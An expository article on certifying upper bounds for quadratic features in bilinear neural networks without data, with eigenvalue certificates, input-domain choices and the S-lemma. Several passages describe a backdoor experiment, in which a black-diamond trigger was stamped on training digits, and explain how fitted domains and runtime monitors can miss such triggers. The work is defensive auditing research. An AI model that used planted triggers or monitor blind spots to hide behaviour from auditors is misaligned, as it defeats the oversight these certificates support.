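# Proving upper limits on the activation of interpretable neural-network features without a dataset

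## Features as quadratic functions of the input

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer to produce an answer. The intermediate lists make up the network's internal state. Interpretability research studies what those numbers represent, and its basic unit is the *feature*, a scalar function of the internal state that responds to a recognisable concept. The value of a feature is its *activation*. For example, a negation feature has a high activation when the text contains a word like "not" and a low one otherwise. In some networks a feature is a polynomial in the layer's inputs, and anyone who has the weights can write out its coefficients. Researchers can then ask how high the activation can go over all permitted inputs, including inputs nobody has tried, and answer with a proof that uses the weights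 and no dataset.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) uses "feature" loosely for any direction in activation space that looks interpretable. The definition above is broader because it also includes nonlinear functions.

### Learning what a feature responds to

Researchers normally interpret a feature by running a large collection of text or images through the network and describing what the inputs that activate the feature most have in common. Often another language model writes the description (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). The features themselves usually come from data too, through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to write a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*,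 named one SAE feature in a small story-writing model "not-good" on this kind of evidence. Its top examples were words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and it pushed the model towards positive words such as "good" and "safe".

A label like that summarises only the inputs somebody tried. The feature is defined on every input, and its values at a million points don't bound its value at another. For example, suppose a feature is $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and one of the two numbers is always zero in the dataset. The feature looks dead because its activation is zero on the whole dataset, yet at $x = (1, 1)$ it equals 1. Pearce and colleagues' "not-good" feature is a real example that behaves much like an AND gate. Negation and negative sentiment each do very little alone, but together they activate it.

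Interpretations of features based on data can also fail on inputs close to that data. Ladner and Althoff replaced one content word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. For SAEs on GPT-2, the overlap fell to 0.27 at the worst layer, and to 0.05 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. The overlap was higher for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.62 and 0.33. Some of the difference comes from the model rather than the SAE, since the model's next-word prediction changed on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a feature that tracks a real change is working correctly.

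The problem is worse when someone deliberately sabotages a model. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. An attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that no ordinary test set contains. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small classifier of house-number digits by stamping a black diamond on 10% of the training images and relabelling them "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time. Accuracy on clean test images was still 81%, so the usual performance test did not reveal the backdoor.

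### From a bilinear layer to a quadratic form

Language models consist largely of attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An ordinary MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function in the middle is what prevents a short formula for the output. A *bilinear layer* gets its nonlinearity from multiplication instead. It applies two matrices to the same input $x$ and multiplies the results element by element:

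$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Lee Sharkey proposed in 2023 that such layers would suit interpretability, and Pearce and colleagues developed the idea. Write $w_a$ and $v_a$ for row $a$ of each matrix, as column vectors. Entry $a$ of the output is then

$$g(x)_a = (w_a^T x)(v_a^T x) = x^T (w_a v_a^T)\, x.$$

The matrix $w_a v_a^T$ lists how strongly each product $x_i x_j$ counts towards that entry. Now suppose that a feature corresponds to some direction $u$ in the output space, so that its activation is the weighted sum $u^T g(x)$. The matrices add up in the same proportions:

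$$u^T g(x) = x^T Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^T.$$

Pearce and colleagues call $Q$ the *interaction matrix*. If the layer ends with another matrix $P$, as in an MLP, the same formula holds with $P^T u$ in place of $u$. A *quadratic feature* is any feature of the form $x^T Q x$, possibly with linear and constant terms added.

In a shallow image classifier, the direction $u$ can be taken directly from the weights, for example as the output direction for the digit 3. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took it from SAEs, and they list the resulting dependence on a dataset among their method's limitations. Even when the choice of feature depends on a dataset, the feature's activation can be bounded without one.

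Only part of $Q$ affects the activation. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric part $\tfrac12(Q + Q^T)$ and an antisymmetric part $A = \tfrac12(Q - Q^T)$, for which $A^T = -A$. Since $x^T A x$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose:

$$x^T A x = x^T A^T x = -x^T A x,$$

and the only number equal to its own negative is zero. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing for any input, so one can discard it. In the two-number example, $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ give

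$$w v^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both matrices produce $x_1 x_2$. Symmetrisation has two uses. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues, on which the exact bounds for a sphere depend. It also removes an ambiguity: Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that two bilinear layers with different weights compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised coefficients agree. From here on $Q$ is always symmetric. For the story-writing model, whose internal vectors have 512 entries, that leaves 131,328 distinct coefficients per feature.

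Many layers also add constants, or biases. Expanding the product shows what they do:

$$(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx + c \odot Wx + b \odot Vx + b \odot c.$$

The biases add linear and constant terms, which appending a 1 to the input absorbs. With $\tilde{x} = (x, 1)$, $\tilde{W} = [W\; b]$ and $\tilde{V} = [V\; c]$, the layer becomes $(\tilde{W}\tilde{x}) \odot (\tilde{V}\tilde{x})$, and every feature is again a pure quadratic form, now in one more variable. When maximizing a feature, the last entry of $\tilde{x}$ must stay at 1. A calculation that lets it vary with the others still gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may be far above the feature's value on any real input.

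When a feature's activation is a pure quadratic form, it is the same at $x$ and at $-x$. The feature therefore responds as strongly to the negatives of its top examples as to the examples themselves, though the dataset may never contain those negatives. Multiplying the input by $t$ also multiplies the activation by $t^2$, so an activation that is positive for some input grows without limit as that input is scaled up. A maximum exists only relative to an *input domain*, the set of inputs that the bound covers, such as a sphere, a box or all token sequences of a given length (a token is a word or word fragment).

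### Quadratic features in ordinary networks

Few networks in use have bilinear layers. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, obtain quadratic features from models that lack them. A bilinear autoencoder takes the internal state $x$ of any model and computes a set of outputs, called latents, each of which is the product of two linear functions:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j^T x)(r_j^T x).$$

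A bilinear latent is a quadratic feature with $Q_j = \tfrac12(l_j r_j^T + r_j l_j^T)$. It has no cutoff and can be negative, whereas an ordinary SAE latent is a single linear function followed by a cutoff that sets low values to zero.

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$, whereas the bilinear one is trained to reconstruct all the pairwise products $x_i x_j$, about a million of them for the 1,024-entry states that Dooms and Gauderis used. An algebraic shortcut lets them compute the error without building the full table of products. Their main example autoencoders have 16,384 latents and were trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. The simplest version took around ten minutes to train on a consumer graphics card.

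A weighted sum of these latents is still a quadratic form, with matrix $\sum_j c_j Q_j$, so the same bounding methods apply to a concept that the autoencoder spreads over several latents. Such concepts seem to exist. For example, one combination arranges the first digits of years around an off-centre circle. Dooms and Gauderis looked at about 50 candidate combinations and found some structure beyond linear directions in roughly half. They displayed the most interesting ones, so the published examples are not typical. They list verifying safety properties as future work. A bound on one of these latents would cover vectors at layer 18, but it would not show which of those vectors text can produce.

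### The cost in performance

Features with exact quadratic formulas would have little practical use if bilinear layers made models much worse. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a layer common in competitive language models that has the same two-matrix design but passes one side through a smooth nonlinear gate before multiplying. They trained six-layer models of roughly 30 million parameters on simple stories. After equal amounts of data, the bilinear model reached a loss (prediction error, lower is better) of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model reached 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less training to match the bilinear result. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU. They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually making the gate linear during further training. When they stopped after 400 million tokens, its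 loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same further training without the change, and the difference was still shrinking.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested models with up to about 500 million parameters. He trained four models, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU layers with standard or bilinear attention, and counted the batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice between bilinear and SwiGLU layers made almost no difference. Replacing the attention as well, which makes nearly the whole network polynomial, required about 4% more data. Riggs treats the 4% figure cautiously because bilinear attention had 10% more parameters and the timing comparison assumes equal speed per step. He gives a range from 15% worse to 10% better. The polynomial variants did much worse at the size of GPT-2 small. He suspects that the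 training recipe he borrowed was over-tuned to standard attention at that size.

Other results are somewhat less favorable. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) found that stacks of one to four bilinear layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate on house-number digits than conventional networks of the same depth. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) lists reduced performance and data inefficiency among the drawbacks of existing weight-based methods, and proposes a modified activation function to avoid them. Overall, the drop in performance looks small at the sizes tested. But the largest model in any of these experiments has 1.1 billion parameters, and it is not known how large the drop would be at the scale of the leading commercial models.

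### Upper bounds, lower bounds and certificates

Let $f^*$ be the maximum activation of a feature over its input domain. A *lower bound* is a number less than or equal to $f^*$, and an *upper bound* is a number greater than or equal to $f^*$. The feature's activation on any input is a lower bound, whether that input is the top example in a dataset or the result of an optimiser that adjusts the input step by step to increase the activation. A better search raises the lower bound, but an upper bound requires a proof unless the search tries every input in the domain.

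The feature $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ shows both sides. Let the domain be the unit circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. A dataset containing only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives a lower bound of 0, and trying $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises it to 0.48. For the upper bound, note that everywhere on the circle

$$\tfrac12 - x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so $x_1 x_2$ never exceeds ½. That identity is a *certificate*, a checkable proof that a feature never exceeds a stated value anywhere in the input domain. Finding a certificate may take a lot of computation, but a reader can check this one with a line of algebra, without trusting whoever found it. The bound is exact, since the feature equals ½ when $x_1 = x_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$.

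For larger problems, the certified upper bound rarely matches the highest activation found by search. If the gap is large, either the search has missed a strongly activating input or the bound is loose, and the two values alone are not enough to tell which.

### The 2024 proposal and later work

Pearce and colleagues raised the possibility of such proofs in one sentence of their discussion, writing that "we could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" by measuring the weights that an explanation of the layer leaves out. They did not carry this out, but such a proof could work as follows. Suppose a researcher understands a small part $K$ of a feature's interaction matrix $Q$ and uses it to explain the feature, leaving a remainder $R = Q - K$. If $x^T R x$ is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the domain, then the feature's activation there cannot exceed $\varepsilon$ plus the maximum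 of $x^T K x$.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for a language-model feature over a whole input domain, though several results each come close in some respect. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, count only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse this multiplicative structure directly.

Dooms and colleagues give a guarantee from weights alone, but it covers the error in a network's coefficients rather than a feature's activation. Their algorithm shrinks a stack of bilinear layers by dropping unimportant internal dimensions, and a formula guarantees that the coefficients of the smaller network differ from the original's by at most a chosen fraction of their overall size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs of the two networks therefore differ by at most the coefficient error times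 $\|\tilde{x}\|^n$, where $n$ is the degree of the polynomial. For their three-layer network $n$ is 8, so this limit on outputs quickly becomes useless as inputs grow. They leave the relationship between coefficient error and the network's loss to future work.

Comparing weights can also reveal a change that is hard to see on clean data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the similarity of two polynomial networks from their coefficients, and the result equals an average over random Gaussian inputs. They scored how sharply similarity dropped between versions of the digit classifier from before and after the backdoor was planted. The score was 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images, 0.24 with the weight-based measure, and 0.43 when they restricted that measure to the digit "9". However, an average does not give an upper limit, because a function can be small on average and still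 spike on a narrow set of inputs. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the attack.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) offers a "certification framework" for SAEs whose certificates are statistical generalisation bounds. These bounds limit a model's expected error on new data from the same source, but not its error on a single extreme input.

Ladner and Althoff come closest to certifying a feature. They build a continuous region around a given sentence that contains the synonyms of each word, then use neural-network verification software to prove that an SAE's reconstruction stays within some distance $\delta$ of the model's real internal state throughout the region. As above, attacks give a lower bound on the worst error and the verifier gives an upper bound. At layer 1 of GPT-2 they proved a typical $\delta$ below 1, and the error grew in later layers. Retraining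 the SAE with verification in mind cut the certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. Current verifiers cannot propagate a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new one at each layer from sampled states. Their guarantees therefore hold only near one sentence and for one layer at a time. They cover which features stay active and do not bound how active a feature can become.

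## Choosing the set of inputs the bound covers

A quadratic feature has no upper bound over all real vectors if its matrix $Q$ has a positive eigenvalue, regardless of its linear and constant terms. Almost every bilinear feature has a positive eigenvalue. For a single product $(w^Tx)(v^Tx)$, the largest eigenvalue is $\tfrac12(w^Tv + \|w\|\|v\|)$, which is positive unless $v$ points exactly opposite to $w$.

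A bound that uses no data has to take its input domain from the architecture, for example from a normalisation step, the range of a pixel or the list of tokens. The bound covers every state the network can reach only if the domain contains them all. Including impossible states is a less serious mistake than omitting reachable ones, because it can only make the bound looser.

### Normalisation and the sphere

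Language models usually normalise the internal state before each layer reads it. The most common method, RMSNorm, divides the state $h$ by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

$$x = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, work out the geometry. Before the gain, every output lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, which is 32 for a state with 1,024 entries. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt{d}\,|\gamma_i|$. This adds no difficulty. Write $x = \Gamma s$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains and $s$ lies on the sphere. Then

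$$x^TQx = s^T(\Gamma Q \Gamma)s,$$

so one can fold the gains into the matrix and return to the sphere, where eigenvalues give the exact maximum.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and usually adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean forces the entries of $s$ to sum to zero, and the bias shifts the ellipsoid, which adds linear and constant terms to the feature. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that once the bias is subtracted, every output is orthogonal to the vector with entries $1/\gamma_i$. Losing one dimension out of hundreds usually changes the bound very little, unless the feature's top eigenvector lies close to the missing direction.

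Riechers also notes that implementations add a small constant, by default $10^{-5}$, to avoid dividing by zero, so real outputs fall slightly inside the ellipsoid. A strict proof should therefore cover the ellipsoid's interior as well as its surface. For a pure quadratic form with a positive eigenvalue, including the interior doesn't change the maximum, because scaling an input up to the surface only increases a positive activation. With linear terms, the maximum can lie in the interior, so a bound computed only for the surface could be too low.

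All of this applies to the vector a layer reads. The *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no fixed length in the standard design, so a feature defined directly on it needs some other domain. Zhang and colleagues propose a design that fixes the length by rotating the state at each layer instead of adding to it. In 36-layer models of about 0.77 billion parameters, one version reached a validation loss of 2.832 on educational web text, against 2.866 for the standard design. At 12 layers the standard design was slightly better. They used a single random seed, so small differences are weak evidence, but fixing the length at every layer doesn't seem to raise the loss much.

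### Tokens and unreachable states

The sphere contains far more points than text can produce, because a language model receives only token sequences, and there are finitely many of any given length. In a model that reads left to right, the state at the first position depends on one token, so running the model once per vocabulary entry finds a feature's exact maximum at that position. For Zhang and colleagues' models, this takes 50,304 runs. The method works at any layer and for any feature, polynomial or not.

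There are about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. By a rough count, one modern GPU could run a 120-million-parameter model on all of them in about an hour. Running it on all three-token sequences would take a few years, and about $10^{4814}$ sequences fill a 1,024-token window. An auditor also cannot shorten the list by merging prompts that lead to the same state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts almost surely produce different states.

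In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) show that the internal states prompts can produce are isolated points in activation space, and they call the rest of the space "holes". They proved that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal states, almost surely moves a state into a hole. They also tested this on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its internal states by trying every token at each position in turn. The algorithm recovered the prompts behind ordinary states but failed at the first token on every steered one. It avoids searching exponentially many prompts because it is given the state to match at each position, whereas a search for the highest activation has no state to match.

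The existence of holes does not by itself make a sphere bound loose. For two points $x$ and $y$ on the sphere at distance $\delta$,

$$|x^TQx - y^TQy| = |(x-y)^TQ(x+y)| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\|Q\|\,\delta,$$

where $\|Q\|$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign. If some prompt lands near the worst point on the sphere, the bound is nearly tight even though no prompt lands exactly there. There are certainly enough prompts for this. By a standard covering argument, fewer than $10^{1016}$ well-placed points come within a tenth of the radius of every point on a sphere in 768 dimensions, the state size of Zhang and colleagues' smallest model. But trained models have no obvious reason to spread their states so evenly, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near misses to future work.

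Averages measured on text are a poor reason to remove part of the sphere from the domain. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that the states of Llama-3 8B are on average orthogonal to the all-ones vector, with very little spread, although RMSNorm doesn't force this. But a random point on a sphere with thousands of dimensions is also nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction, so the result is weak evidence that text avoids this one in particular. And a single unusual prompt could have a large component along the all-ones vector without changing the average much.

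### Pixels and the box

Image software usually rescales each pixel to a value between 0 and 1, so images with $n$ pixel values lie in the box $[0,1]^n$. Unlike the sphere, the box leaves out the negatives of real images, but it still consists almost entirely of inputs that don't look like pictures. For example, if every entry of $Q$ is non-negative, the activation is largest at the all-white image, where it equals the sum of the entries.

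*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to verify a network that Audi developed to choose a car's next waypoint from camera images. Verification over the full pixel box always produced counterexamples, which experts rejected as too far from anything a camera would see; some had no texture at all. Such images are unhelpful in a proof about road safety, but an auditor looking for a backdoor has less reason to discard them, because an attacker who can upload an image file can choose any pixel values.

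Exact maximisation over a box is hard in general, and the usual substitute is a semidefinite relaxation. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues present their method for boxes in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), but note that it accepts any quadratic constraint on the input. So an auditor could also use it for spheres and ellipsoids.

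### Dictionary activations and the cone

A sparse autoencoder offers a different way to describe the domain. It approximates the state as $x \approx Fz$, where the columns of $F$ are dictionary directions and $z$ lists their activations, none of them negative. As Pearce and colleagues do when they study interactions between dictionary features, one can rewrite the quadratic in these coordinates:

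$$x^TQx \approx z^TMz, \qquad M = F^TQF.$$

Restricting the inputs to the cone of vectors $z$ with no negative entries can tighten a bound considerably. For example, the feature $-z_1z_2$ reaches ½ on the unit circle, at $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, but never exceeds 0 when both activations are nonnegative.

A cone has no outer edge, so the domain also needs a limit on size. Suppose the activations add up to 1. Then $z^TMz$ never exceeds $t$ exactly when

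$$t\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)^2 - z^TMz \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \ge 0.$$

A symmetric matrix whose quadratic form is never negative on this cone is called *copositive*, so the condition is that $tJ - M$ is copositive, where $J$ is the all-ones matrix. If the total is $s$ instead of 1, the bound becomes $ts^2$. The autoencoder's weights give a value for $s$. If latent $i$ is $e_i^Tx + b_i$ with negative values set to zero, and $x$ has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, the latent cannot exceed $\max(0, \sqrt{d}\,\|e_i\| + b_i)$. The sum of these limits is a valid but very loose value for $s$, because it counts every latent at its maximum at once.

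This choice makes the bound harder to compute. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) explains that checking that a matrix has no negative eigenvalue takes polynomial time, while checking copositivity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Palomba, Slot and colleagues (2025) give a classic example of why in *Computational complexity of sum-of-squares bounds for copositive programs*. Finding the size of the largest set of mutually unconnected points in a graph is a hard problem, and it can be solved by minimising a quadratic over non-negative vectors that sum to 1. A fast exact method for all such quadratics would therefore solve the graph problem too.

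Auditors can still look for proofs that work some of the time. A matrix is copositive if it is the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries, and a semidefinite program can search for such a split. Palomba and colleagues note that every copositive matrix with up to four rows has one, but some larger ones don't. Ahmadi, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Disjunctive Sum of Squares*, instead divide the cone into smaller cones and prove the bound on each separately. Size is another obstacle, since $M$ has about 134 million distinct coefficients for a dictionary of 16,384 directions.

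The cone may also exclude no internal states, because non-negative combinations of dictionary directions may reach every vector when the dictionary has many more directions than the state has dimensions. A more useful constraint is that only a few latents are active at once, and certain pairs may never be active together. Limiting the number of active latents brings the domain closer to the states that occur in practice, but the auditor must then account for a huge number of possible active sets. This domain also doesn't come from the architecture alone, because an autoencoder learns its dictionary from data.

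### How large a domain to use

A simple domain can give a bound far above a feature's average value. For example, on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, the feature $(w^Tx)^2$ has an average of $\|w\|^2$ and a maximum of $d\,\|w\|^2$, so with 1,024 dimensions the bound is 1,024 times the average. The feature reaches this maximum only when the state is parallel to $w$. To rule out such states, an auditor has to know something about which states occur, and including that knowledge makes the domain more complicated and means the optimisation requires more computation.

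The sphere is a sensible domain to try first. If its bound is below the level that would cause concern, the auditor can stop, because the guarantee covers every text. A tighter domain is worth the extra work only if the sphere's bound is too high to be useful. The auditor can also intersect several domains, as long as each one contains all the reachable states.

Averaging over inputs also involves an implicit choice of which inputs to cover. The similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues averages over Gaussian inputs, which can have any length, but in high dimensions nearly all of them have length close to $\sqrt{d}$. The result is therefore close to an average over the RMSNorm sphere.

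### Fitting the domain to data

Cheng and colleagues replaced the pixel box with a region fitted to the network's internal states. They ran training images from a stretch of German motorway through the network and recorded the minimum and maximum of each neuron in a layer near the output. These ranges were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. Using a fitted region, they proved that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer far left when the road bends right. They failed to prove that it never outputs a suggestion to go straight on such a road, and suspected that the network itself was the cause.

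The proof holds only while the internal state stays inside the region, so a monitor has to check every input while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the same arrangement, with a safety margin added to each neuron's range.

A bound can be checked without the dataset even if data was used to choose the region it covers, because the statement "if the state is in this region, the feature is at most $t$" follows from the weights. The claim that future inputs will stay in the region, however, is empirical. This makes using data to choose the region riskier than using data to choose the feature. If the feature is poorly chosen, the auditor has bounded something unimportant, but a region that is too small gives no guarantee for the unusual inputs that the certificate was supposed to cover in addition to ordinary testing.

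Which triggers a fitted domain excludes depends on how tightly it fits the data. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors of a digit classifier trained without regularisation to build a mask confined to edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding the mask made the classifier mistake other digits for the one they had chosen. A domain that drops the top 1% of values at each pixel would fix those edge pixels at zero and exclude the mask. A domain that spans each pixel's minimum to maximum might include it, because one image in which a pixel is bright is enough to widen that pixel's range.

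Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues placed their trigger, a black diamond, in the upper-right corner of the image. Ordinary photographs have dark corners too, so even per-pixel ranges taken only from clean images would probably include the diamond. A domain that captures how pixels vary together would be more likely to exclude it. Dathathri and colleagues mention building such a domain by describing natural changes, such as lighting, through the internal variables of a generative model. If the auditor instead fits the domain to the poisoned training set, where 10% of the images contain the diamond, the domain will include it.

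A monitor can detect triggers that the region excludes by raising an alarm whenever the state lies outside it. When the state lies inside, the certificate limits the feature. This protection is practical only if ordinary inputs rarely set off the alarm, which favours a looser region and therefore a weaker bound. The monitor also starts only at deployment, so in an audit before release, triggers outside the region remain uncovered.

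## Exact bounds for a quadratic feature on a sphere

RMSNorm places a layer's inputs on a sphere, and on a sphere the maximum of a quadratic feature is the squared radius times the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. An *eigenvector* of $Q$ is a direction that $Q$ stretches without turning, so that $Qv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. A symmetric matrix with $d$ rows has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. Call them $v_1, \dots, v_d$, ordered from the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ down to the smallest $\lambda_d$. In these coordinates the activation has no cross terms:

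$$x^TQx = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^Tx)^2.$$

On a sphere of radius $R$, the squares $(v_i^Tx)^2$ add up to $\|x\|^2 = R^2$. The activation is therefore $R^2$ times a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$\max_{\|x\|=R} x^TQx = R^2\lambda_1.$$

The feature reaches this value at $x = Rv_1$ and at $x = -Rv_1$. The same algebra supplies the certificate, since everywhere on the sphere

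$$R^2\lambda_1 - x^TQx = \sum_i (\lambda_1 - \lambda_i)(v_i^Tx)^2,$$

and no term on the right is negative. One calculation thus returns both a proof and the worst input, with no relaxation gap between them.

Similarly, the smallest eigenvalue gives the minimum, $R^2\lambda_d$. The minimum is useful when negative activations have their own meaning. For example, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) shows a hand-picked quadratic feature of the language model Qwen 3.5 that is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts.

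### One product

For a single product $(w^Tx)(v^Tx)$ there is a closed formula. The symmetric matrix is $Q = \tfrac12(wv^T + vw^T)$, which sends every vector perpendicular to both $w$ and $v$ to zero. At most two eigenvalues are therefore nonzero, and their eigenvectors lie in the plane of $w$ and $v$. Try $x = \|v\|w + \|w\|v$, which points halfway between the two directions:

$$Qx = \tfrac12\big(w\,(v^Tx) + v\,(w^Tx)\big) = \tfrac12\big(w^Tv + \|w\|\|v\|\big)\,x.$$

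So $x$ is an eigenvector. Replacing the plus sign in $x$ with a minus gives the other one, and the two eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_\pm = \tfrac12\big(w^Tv \pm \|w\|\|v\|\big).$$

Take $w = (3,4)$ and $v = (5,0)$. Both have length 5 and $w^Tv = 15$, so the eigenvalues are 20 and −5. The worst input of length 1 is $(2,1)/\sqrt5$, where each factor equals $10/\sqrt5$ and their product is 20. Written out, the feature is $15x_1^2 + 20x_1x_2$, and its certificate is

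$$20(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - (15x_1^2 + 20x_1x_2) = 5(x_1 - 2x_2)^2.$$

A cruder method bounds each factor by its own maximum and multiplies, which gives $\|w\|\|v\| = 25$. No input reaches 25, because the two factors peak in different directions. In general, the ratio of the crude bound to the exact one is $1/\cos^2(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. This ratio is 2 for perpendicular vectors and grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 180°. Randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an auditor should expect the exact formula to roughly halve the bound.

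### Several products

Most features are sums of many products, one for each hidden unit of the layer. Bounding each product separately and adding the bounds is valid but can be very loose. For example, each of $x_1^2, \dots, x_d^2$ has a maximum of 1 on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, so this method bounds their sum by $d$, even though the sum equals 1 everywhere on the sphere. It is better to add the matrices first and compute the largest eigenvalue of the total.

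A single bound can also cover every feature of a layer, without choosing a direction $u$. For cases with no meaningful directions, Pearce and colleagues flatten each output's interaction matrix into a row of $d^2$ numbers and compute a singular value decomposition of the stacked rows. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the largest factor by which the stacked matrix can stretch any vector. The layer's output is this matrix times the vector of products $x_ix_j$, which has norm $\|x\|^2$, so no feature with a unit direction $u$ can exceed $\sigma_1R^2$ on the sphere.

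Pearce and colleagues used the decomposition to find important output directions but did not derive a bound from it. In a digit classifier, the leading direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, chiefly 5. The bound is not exact, because the leading list of $d^2$ coefficients need not match the products of any real input. But those coefficients, arranged as a symmetric matrix whose squared entries sum to 1, must have an eigenvalue with absolute value at least $1/\sqrt d$. The bound is therefore at most $\sqrt d$ times the largest activation that some direction reaches, or about 23 times for $d = 512$. Because the auditor chooses no features, this bound avoids the dataset dependence that an SAE introduces.

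### Linear and constant terms

Biases, and the shift in LayerNorm, turn the feature into

$$f(x) = x^TQx + b^Tx + c.$$

If the quadratic has linear terms, the domain has to be the whole ball $\|x\| \le R$. Maximising a quadratic over a ball is called the *trust-region problem*. The name comes from optimisation algorithms that approximate a complicated function by a quadratic and use the approximation only inside a ball, called the trust region.

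The result that solves it is the *S-lemma*, which the control theorist Yakubovich proved in 1971. In the form given by Hall (2017), in *ORF 523 Lecture 12*, it concerns two quadratic functions $q_a$ and $q_b$, with $q_a$ positive at some point. If $q_b(x) \ge 0$ wherever $q_a(x) \ge 0$, then there is a number $\mu \ge 0$ such that

$$q_b(x) \ge \mu\, q_a(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Neither function has to be convex. To apply the lemma, let $q_a(x) = R^2 - \|x\|^2$, which is non-negative exactly on the ball and positive at its centre, and let $q_b(x) = t - f(x)$. Then $t$ is an upper bound on the feature exactly when some $\mu \ge 0$ makes $t - f(x) - \mu(R^2 - \|x\|^2)$ non-negative for all $x$. Hall shows that this is the same as requiring the matrix

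$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \mu I - Q & -\tfrac12 b \\ -\tfrac12 b^T & t - c - \mu R^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

to have no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest such $t$ is a semidefinite program with only two unknowns, $t$ and $\mu$. The certificate is the identity

$$t - f(x) = \mu\,(R^2 - \|x\|^2) + \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}^T M \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inside the ball, both terms on the right are non-negative, and we can write the last one as a sum of squares by expanding $M$ in its eigenvectors.

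The eigenvectors of $Q$ reduce the problem to a single unknown. For any $\mu$ greater than both 0 and $\lambda_1$, the smallest valid $t$ is

$$t(\mu) = c + \mu R^2 + \frac14\sum_i \frac{(v_i^Tb)^2}{\mu - \lambda_i}.$$

Every such $\mu$ gives a valid bound, and minimising over $\mu$ gives the exact maximum.

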